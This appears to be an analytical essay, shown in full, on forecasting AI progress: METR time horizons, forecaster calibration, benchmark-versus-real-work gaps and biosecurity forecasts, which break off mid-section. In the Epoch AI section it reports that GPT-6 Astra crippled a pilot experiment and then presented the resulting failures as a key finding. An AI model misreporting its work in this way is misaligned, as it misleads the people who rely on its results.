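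*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The later models score higher, so the factor of two depends on an ECI point representing the same amount of improvement at high scores as at lower ones. It also depends on the shape of the trend. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted the same data well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. It is reasonable to believe that progress at Anthropic sped up, but the exact factor is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

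### How far one new point should move a trend

A striking new result tempts people to redraw the whole line. Suppose that eleven models, released three months apart, lie exactly on a trend with a doubling time of 4.3 months. A twelfth comes out three months later, when the trend points to 8 hours, and METR measures 16. The forecast for month-long tasks then depends on what the forecaster does with the new point:

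| Treatment of the 16-hour result | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 4.3 months | 19 months |
| Refit the line, giving the point a quarter of the usual weight | 4.2 months | 18 months |
| Refit the line, giving all points equal weight | 4.1 months | 17 months |
| Start from the new point and keep the old rate | 4.3 months | 15 months |
| Draw a line through the last two points | 1.8 months | 6 months |

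Refitting the trend is right if the new model's distance from the line is mostly measurement error, while starting from the new point is right if the model really is that good and later ones will build on it. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true should choose a date between the two results, which means bringing the forecast forward by two to four months. The quarter weight suits a measurement with twice the usual error, and errors of that size are common near the top of a test suite. Extending a line through the last two points is a mistake in either case, because it treats all the error in both measurements as growth.

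Claude Opus 4.6 was a milder case. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would have reached about 8 hours when Opus 4.6 came out roughly two and a half months later. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval that easily included 8. Cotra, who had expected slower progress, took the result as a sign that the earlier forecast was too conservative, but did not take the 12 hours literally. That seems right. The result was a good reason to raise a forecast that used the old 7-month doubling time, but hardly any reason to change one that already used 4.3 months.

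One model's result also cannot show which of the recent doubling times is correct. After three months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is only 10% longer than one that doubles every 4.3 months. It is 46% longer after a year and twice as long only after about two years.

Several models in a row above the trend are stronger evidence than one, but not by as much as their number suggests, because they share the same tasks and the same errors in the estimates of how long those tasks take humans. If three successive models each had twice the time horizon expected from the old trend, that constant gap would fit a single jump better than faster growth. The old doubling time would still apply after the jump, even though refitting the line would shorten the estimate from 4.3 months to 3.9. A forecaster should look for a gap that widens from one model to the next on a fixed set of tasks before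 concluding that growth has sped up.

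## How accurate forecasters of AI progress have been

A forecaster who extends a trend must still make choices, such as which years to include and how much to allow for a slowdown. Several groups have published forecasts that involved such choices, and the outcomes are now known.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If they give each of 100 events a 20% chance, about 20 should happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. In that analysis, events happened at roughly the predicted rate overall, but the crowds' probabilities were consistently too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

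A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be of little use. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

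AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. If AI had not reached that standard, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

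Forecasters have no reason to exaggerate or hedge under this formula. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. A person who believes the chance is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 20%, 0.20 by saying 0% and 0.25 by saying 50%.

A very bad score on one question is weak evidence that a forecaster is inaccurate, because even when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will happen. Average scores over many questions are more informative if all the forecasters answered the same questions. On ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports average Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5.

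### From large misses to near hits

The Olympiad question comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four of those concerned AI achievements, and both groups had thought all four outcomes unlikely:

| Outcome reached | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
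| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes are far from independent, because better language models raise all four results. The chance of seeing them all is at most the smallest number in each column, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. If the outcomes were independent, the chances would be 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 500. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and much weaker evidence that the experts did.

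Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy overall, so the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other topics.

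Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in other contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts how the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. Their predictions were too low, as were forecasters' predictions in a follow-up contest for 2023. Experts' predictions in these contests were even lower. Which group did worse therefore varied between contests, but both kept guessing too low.

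Forecasts in a survey about 2025 were much more accurate. The AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. Some respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range that should contain the result four times in five.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
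|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On average, 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result, almost exactly the ideal share. That is encouraging but weaker evidence than the 684 intervals suggest, because all the intervals for a benchmark were checked against the same result, so the survey in effect tested calibration on five related events.

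The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck, because it pooled two groups of forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The RE-Bench forecast is also less exact than it looks, because the final score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and stronger models may not have been tested.

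The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, and the organisers caused part of it. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they gave respondents a starting score of 35% because they did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same improvement from 45%, their median would have been about 72%, halving the 20-point error. Epoch AI read respondents' written reasons and found two more causes. Some people said the benchmark looked hard without extending its trend, and others expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

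On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters predicted a score seven percentage points too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, partly because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's later audit weakens that argument because it found that models had memorised some answers, so the 87% may include faulty problems that no model could have solved otherwise. The forecasters may have been roughly right about the models' abilities but underestimated how much faulty problems would lower the scores.

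### Risk ratings and revenue

The same 421 people did less well on questions closer to real-world effects. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium, 65% that it would raise model autonomy from low to medium, and 30% that it would raise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk from medium to high. All three questions resolved "yes". The medians' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

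That poor average depends on how the organisers settled the CBRN question. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. They later resolved it "yes" because, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of high risk. Without that question, the average is 0.14. Three questions are too few to show whether people forecast risk ratings badly, but many respondents made the same mistake in their written reasons. They argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models would not invent truly novel threats. They overlooked that a model could also be rated high for giving substantial help to people with basic training. In a separate study, superforecasters and biology experts underestimated the same kind of help.

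The revenue forecasts were more clearly wrong. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of the 80% intervals contained the result. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it, the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion.

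But forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suspects that a lack of good data explains why forecasts were less accurate on real-world questions. Another likely reason is that these outcomes depend on what customers, companies and voters do with AI, which benchmarks do not measure.

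### Forecasts overtaken before their deadline

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides a more recent record. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in 2025 to track what experts and the public believe about AI through monthly surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

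Forecasters in Wave 8 of the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest METR had measured before the survey was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

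The medians look reasonable if the original trend, a doubling every 7 months, is assumed to continue. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. At the 4.3-month doubling time that METR found for models since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours. (METR's doubling times are for 50% horizons, but the 80% horizon should grow at about the same rate if the success curve keeps its shape.) The typical panellist's forecast therefore matched a trend METR had already revised. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports forecasting 6 hours as a member of the panel.

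Over longer periods, the panel expected progress to slow sharply. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon took until the end of 2030 to grow from 1.5 hours to eight, its doubling time would be nearly two years. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a doubling time of about 13 months.

An earlier coding forecast failed even faster. In wave 4 of the survey, from November to December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Four earlier models had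 each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was badly wrong about the score, but a jump from one solved problem to five is a noisy measure of how much programming ability improved.

Mathematics produced the largest errors in timing. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous open problems, each with a $1 million reward. Panellists in the top quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040, and those in the bottom quarter gave 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI had found and a computer had checked. The Brier scores for 81% and 30% are 0.04 and 0.49, but they don't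 measure errors in timing, because a panellist who expected a solution in 2039 gets the same excellent score as one who expected it in 2026.

Todd compared many forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and only company leaders had been a little too optimistic. On FrontierMath, Todd forecast scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the best score reached 94% in September 2026.

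Scoring forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates the tendency to guess low, though. A forecast of 3 hours by December is shown to be too low as soon as a model reaches 5 hours, but a forecast of 12 hours can't be shown to be too high until December is over. The forecasts settled early will therefore mostly be underestimates, even if the whole set is unbiased. The same applies to Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026, some of which were surpassed within months, as Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes. Todd's error on FrontierMath is too large for this effect to explain, but the 3-hour forecasts may turn out to be only modestly too low.

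The AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026). It will be a fairer test because, once the year is over, the organisers can score forecasts that were too high as well as those that were too low.

### Whether extrapolation beats judgment

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, on which simple rules do well. The result is a reason to start from the trend, but it does not prove that extending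 trends predicts AI benchmark results better than people do.

For 2025, the survey's hundreds of respondents, many of whom worked in AI, predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as a formula based on release dates and earlier scores. The formula, an S-curve method from Pimpale and colleagues, forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench for January 2026. The survey medians were 88% and 62%. Both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, by similar amounts.

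Extrapolators still have to decide which trend to extend. Todd attributes early 2025 forecasts of slow progress to uncertainty about whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, which led forecasters to choose estimates halfway between the old rate and the new one. That hedge was sensible at the time, but the estimates were too low because the faster trend held. Forecasters also erred by thinking in percentage points, because small gains near the bottom of an S-curve can precede very large ones. After o3, people forecasting FrontierMath results made the opposite mistake and read too much into a single jump.

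A trend line has predicted AI systems' progress at forecasting fairly well. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's linear extrapolation predicted that AI systems would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced probable parity in July 2026 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. A live contest on Metaculus avoids this problem and gave a similar result. Ten professional forecasters were ahead of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

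Superforecasters' low estimates of AI progress may come from a habit that works elsewhere. Most dramatic events in world politics don't happen by the deadline in a forecasting question, so forecasters who assume little change usually score well. The same assumption leads to large errors when a quantity doubles several times before the deadline. LEAP's results fit this explanation, since superforecasters have been revising their views faster than experts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.20 on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs by 0.39. Repeated upward revisions would suggest a bias, though a single one can be a reasonable response to news.

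### Short and long timelines

The 2025 survey also asked when people expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected it by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the AI research benchmarks, the earlier group's mean score was −0.014 and the later group's was +0.059 (higher is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

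A person can expect rapid benchmark progress and still think machines that could replace all workers are far off, if they believe benchmarks leave out most of what makes work hard. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of the short-timeline scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that such machines are decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what the scores mean rather than how fast they will rise. Actual progress also tended to fall between what the two camps expected. Three AI Futures Project staff with public scores ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They did well on Cybench, where progress exceeded the median forecast, but each did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

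The AI Futures Project suggests that the world is "naively" on track for high-level machine intelligence in 2030, since the respondents were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date for it. The accuracy of the group with later dates undermines that inference. If people who expect 2028 and people who expect 2045 predict next year's scores equally well, those scores provide almost no evidence about which of them is right. Forecasters need questions on which the two groups disagree, such as how much revenue or completed research will follow from a given score.

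### How little of this concerns harm

All these records rest on small numbers of questions. One advance in training can push every benchmark above its forecast in the same year, so a year's results may provide little more than one or two independent tests. The respondents are also unusual. The AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half its respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. This group follows AI closely, so its good results forecasting benchmarks may not apply to a panel of economists or government officials.

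Skill at forecasting short-term questions also may not carry over to long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. There is no evidence yet on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. In a partial test from the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought catastrophes were by 2100, so picking the most accurate people does not settle the dispute about risk.

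Nearly all forecasts of harm are unresolved. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in wave 9 of the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Experts thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by then. Nine years without one would therefore be only weak evidence that they were wrong. The median expert also gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid, but no one could realistically make enough observations to distinguish between those two forecasts.

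Forecasts of smaller harms can be checked sooner. The same experts predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, would be $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The 2026 figure will be published long before anyone knows whether progress through 2030 was slow or rapid, so even if it is close to one of the predictions, it will be unclear which one to score.

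## From test scores to real work

Serious harm from AI is still too rare for researchers to check test scores against it, but they can check scores against ordinary work. They give an agent with a known score a job that somebody wants done and see whether the result is good enough to use. Any shortfall from what the score suggested is a rough guide to how much ability the agent loses outside test conditions.

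### Code that passes its tests

An agent solves a SWE-bench Verified problem if its code passes the automatic tests. On a real project, the code also has to satisfy a maintainer, a programmer who decides whether to merge changes into the official version. In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

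Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 fixes that human programmers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it. Suppose an agent's code passes the tests on 58 of 100 problems, and maintainers would merge 23 of those changes. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives 34%, so the gap is 24 percentage points instead of 35. In the study, the correction reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. METR concludes that, even with the correction, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

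The maintainers' reasons ranged from untidy code to changes that broke another part of the program or failed to fix the bug. A forecast of dangerous abilities should not weigh these reasons equally. An attacker needs code that works and has little reason to care about a project's style rules, so an attacker would probably lose less than the full 24 points.

The agents also had only one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas a human programmer usually reads the comments and submits a better version. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the style problems, and does not present the gap as a fundamental limit on the models. The result is a fair estimate of what an unsupervised agent produces, but too pessimistic for an agent working with a competent programmer.

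METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, so the gap may be growing. This evidence is weak because the standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

A gap in percentage points can also widen when the gap in ability has not changed. Suppose human review always divides an agent's odds of success by three. An agent that scores 30% on the test would then have an acceptance rate of 12.5%, and an agent that scores 60% would have a rate of about 33%. The gap between score and acceptance rate grows from 17.5 points to about 27, even though review is equally demanding in both cases.

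### Epoch AI's own work

The human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average, and most jobs involve larger pieces of work. Epoch AI therefore tested agents on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

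Epoch AI graded the models' work by the criteria it would apply to an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task only to a model that met all of them, and it would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a human had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

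In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like the earlier models, none met the standard for employees.

A score of 65% does not mean that agents are 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the criteria the models meet may be the easier ones. Acceptable work must also meet every criterion. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per criterion, it would almost never meet all 20. At 95% it would do so 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. The share of acceptable work could therefore stay near zero through a long period of steady improvement and then rise quickly. Fable 5.1 already usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch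 AI now partly automates that step and has removed it from the test.

The danger from a flawed result depends on who uses it. An expert could spot the mistake in the pilot experiment and rerun the experiment, so even a poor draft might save the expert time. A beginner might not notice the mistake, and an agent working alone would carry it into the next step. Epoch AI's results are therefore stronger evidence that agents cannot yet do such work alone than that agents do not help experts.

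### Work that needs judgment

Models remain weak at work that can't be checked quickly and automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests in its November 2026 suite useful, and models also did worse than people at a second new task, scoring philosophical arguments.

Even so, the models are improving at this work. METR rated the test designs of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The staff still found none of the designs useful, so a design can evidently clear the bar without being ready for use. Forecasters also can't extrapolate a growth rate from two ratings a year apart, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

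OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the company's internal research tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. Two months earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that humans had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours.

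A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours, if OpenAI measures task length in human working time, as METR does. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on METR's extended suite that take a person about a working week. At 40 hours, that is about 13 times as long. The two figures may come from different models, so forecasters can use "about tenfold" only as a rough estimate of the gap.

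### Programmers with and without AI

METR has also run trials that measure how AI affects the speed of people's work, which is closer to uplift than anything an agent does alone. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that in the first trial, in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

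That result applies only to the models of early 2025. By February 2026, METR had follow-up data suggesting that newer models speed developers up materially (*Progress Report*, 2026). The true effect was probably larger than the data showed, because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks when they expected AI to make the work much faster.

The size of this bias depends on which tasks are missing. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for six of them and does nothing for the other four. AI reduces the total from ten hours to seven, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps three of the six faster tasks out of the trial, the seven remaining tasks take 5.5 hours with AI instead of seven, and the measured saving is only 21%.

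Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time they spent on one task was no longer a good measure of how much they got done. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' records. A forecaster who took the 2025 slowdown as proof that benchmark gains meant nothing in practice would have had to abandon that view within about a year.

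### Why agents do worse outside the test

Benchmark tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR's original results suggest that agents succeed less often on messier tasks but don't necessarily improve more slowly on them.

Automatic grading adds to the gap, because a program checks only what its author thought to check. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. Agents' own checks can mislead them in the same way. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft. The models could test their solutions on some cases but not on others, which stayed hidden until the end. Where the researchers could compare the two, solutions scored an average of 18 points lower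 on the hidden cases. The models also overestimated these scores by an average of 21 points, so they often did not know their work needed more testing.

Agents also lack context, as did the contractors who worked far more slowly than METR's own maintainers. Companies can give agents access to documents and past discussions, so this part of the gap may shrink. Missing context does not explain the whole gap, since knowing more about Epoch AI would not have prevented GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the pilot experiment.

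Training is the most likely reason for the gap to grow. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check answers quickly, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Benchmarks also favour checkable tasks, so training may raise scores faster than it improves other work. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

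### When scores are too low

Some scores understate what agents can do. A better scaffold can raise them, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, and so can extra computing time. Cole and colleagues ran six models under different time limits, and all six scored higher with more time. On five of the tasks, going from half the time limit to the full limit raised the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 10 points.

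Repeated attempts also improve results. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score on OWE-Bench, 54.6%, but its best of eight attempts at each task averaged 68.3%. A user may not know which attempt is best, but an agent that chose by its own test results would keep about half of this kind of gain. A well-funded group could therefore get noticeably more from a model than its average score suggests.

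The way researchers choose tasks can also make agents look weaker than they are. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent already got two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the estimated best achievable result. About 400 tasks passed their automated checks, and they kept only 26. Epoch AI dropped its chart task because agents had become good at it. These choices keep a test useful for longer, but a score of 55% or 65% is therefore not the share of all engineering or office work that agents can do.

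Automatic graders also reject some good work, even apart from the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found valid changes for only one of them. In that sample, grading errors favoured the agents far more often than they hurt them.

### A constant gap or a growing one

If real-world time horizons are always a tenth as long as those on METR's suite, agents reach any given real ability later by a fixed amount:

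delay = doubling time × log₂(10)

Closing a tenfold gap takes 3.32 doublings, so the delay is about 12 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months and 23 months with one of 7 months. The delay grows more slowly than the gap. With the shorter doubling time, a fivefold gap means a delay of 8 months and a thirtyfold gap one of 18 months. If a determined user could double an agent's real-world horizon through better elicitation, the tenfold gap would become fivefold and the delay would fall from 12 months to 8.

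The delay keeps growing if real-world horizons double more slowly than benchmark horizons. Suppose the benchmark horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, while the real-world horizon is 4 hours. The table shows how long agents would take to reach a 50% success rate on tasks of each length.

| Length of task | On the benchmark | In real work, constant tenfold gap | In real work, doubling every 7 months |
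|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | Now | 12 months | 23 months |
| One month (167 hours) | 7 months | 19 months | 38 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 32 months | 63 months |

Real work lags the benchmark by a year in every row if the gap is constant. With the slower trend, the lag grows from just under two years for week-long tasks to about three and a half years for year-long ones.

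METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, with horizons at different absolute levels, which supports a constant gap. But those results also come from tests, so they cannot establish what happens outside tests. The maintainer study compares a test with a more realistic standard, but its data are too noisy to distinguish a constant gap from a growing one.

Naam found the 33-fold gap between horizons derived from ECI scores and OpenAI's internal ones at 80% success, and argues that it is growing. The same comparison gives a 41-fold gap for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

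These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. One objection Naam lists is that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% are, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On METR's S-curve with a slope β of 1, this shortens the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%. Four months of data from one company are also weak evidence of a trend, especially since employees may assign harder work as agents improve, while benchmark tasks stay the same.

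Old ratios are also a poor guide. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so when benchmark horizons were around 30 minutes, a tenfold gap could have reflected almost no difference in ability. A tenfold gap between 3 and 30 hours reflects a large difference.

Repeated measurements of real work would eventually show whether the gap is constant or the slower trend holds. A 4-hour real-world horizon would grow in six months to about 13 hours with a constant gap and 7 hours with the slower trend. Measurement error could easily hide that difference. After a year, the horizon would be about 40 hours with a constant gap and 13 hours with the slower trend.

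There is strong evidence that the gap is large, but only weak evidence that it is growing. Odds of about two to one in favour of a constant gap seem reasonable. Leaving aside other uncertainties, a forecaster with those odds would give agents a two-in-three chance of handling month-long real tasks within two years, whereas someone who applied the benchmark trend directly would expect this in seven months. The odds of a growing gap should be higher for dangerous work in which success is slow or hard to confirm, and lower where an agent finds out immediately whether it has succeeded.

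## Biology: a passed benchmark and a failed trial

Biology offers an unusually direct way to check how forecasters treat a benchmark result. A panel of experts stated in advance how much a particular score would raise their forecast of an epidemic, and an AI model reached that score within months. A laboratory trial then tested whether AI helped beginners do practical work and found no significant benefit.

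### The forecast and the pass

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

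The respondents then considered thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming testers evaluated each one in the first quarter of 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions described earlier. The median expert estimated that if AI did this, the risk of an epidemic in 2028 would be 1.5%, five times the original figure. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

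Most respondents did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. By April 2025, SecureBio and the institute had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match that team.

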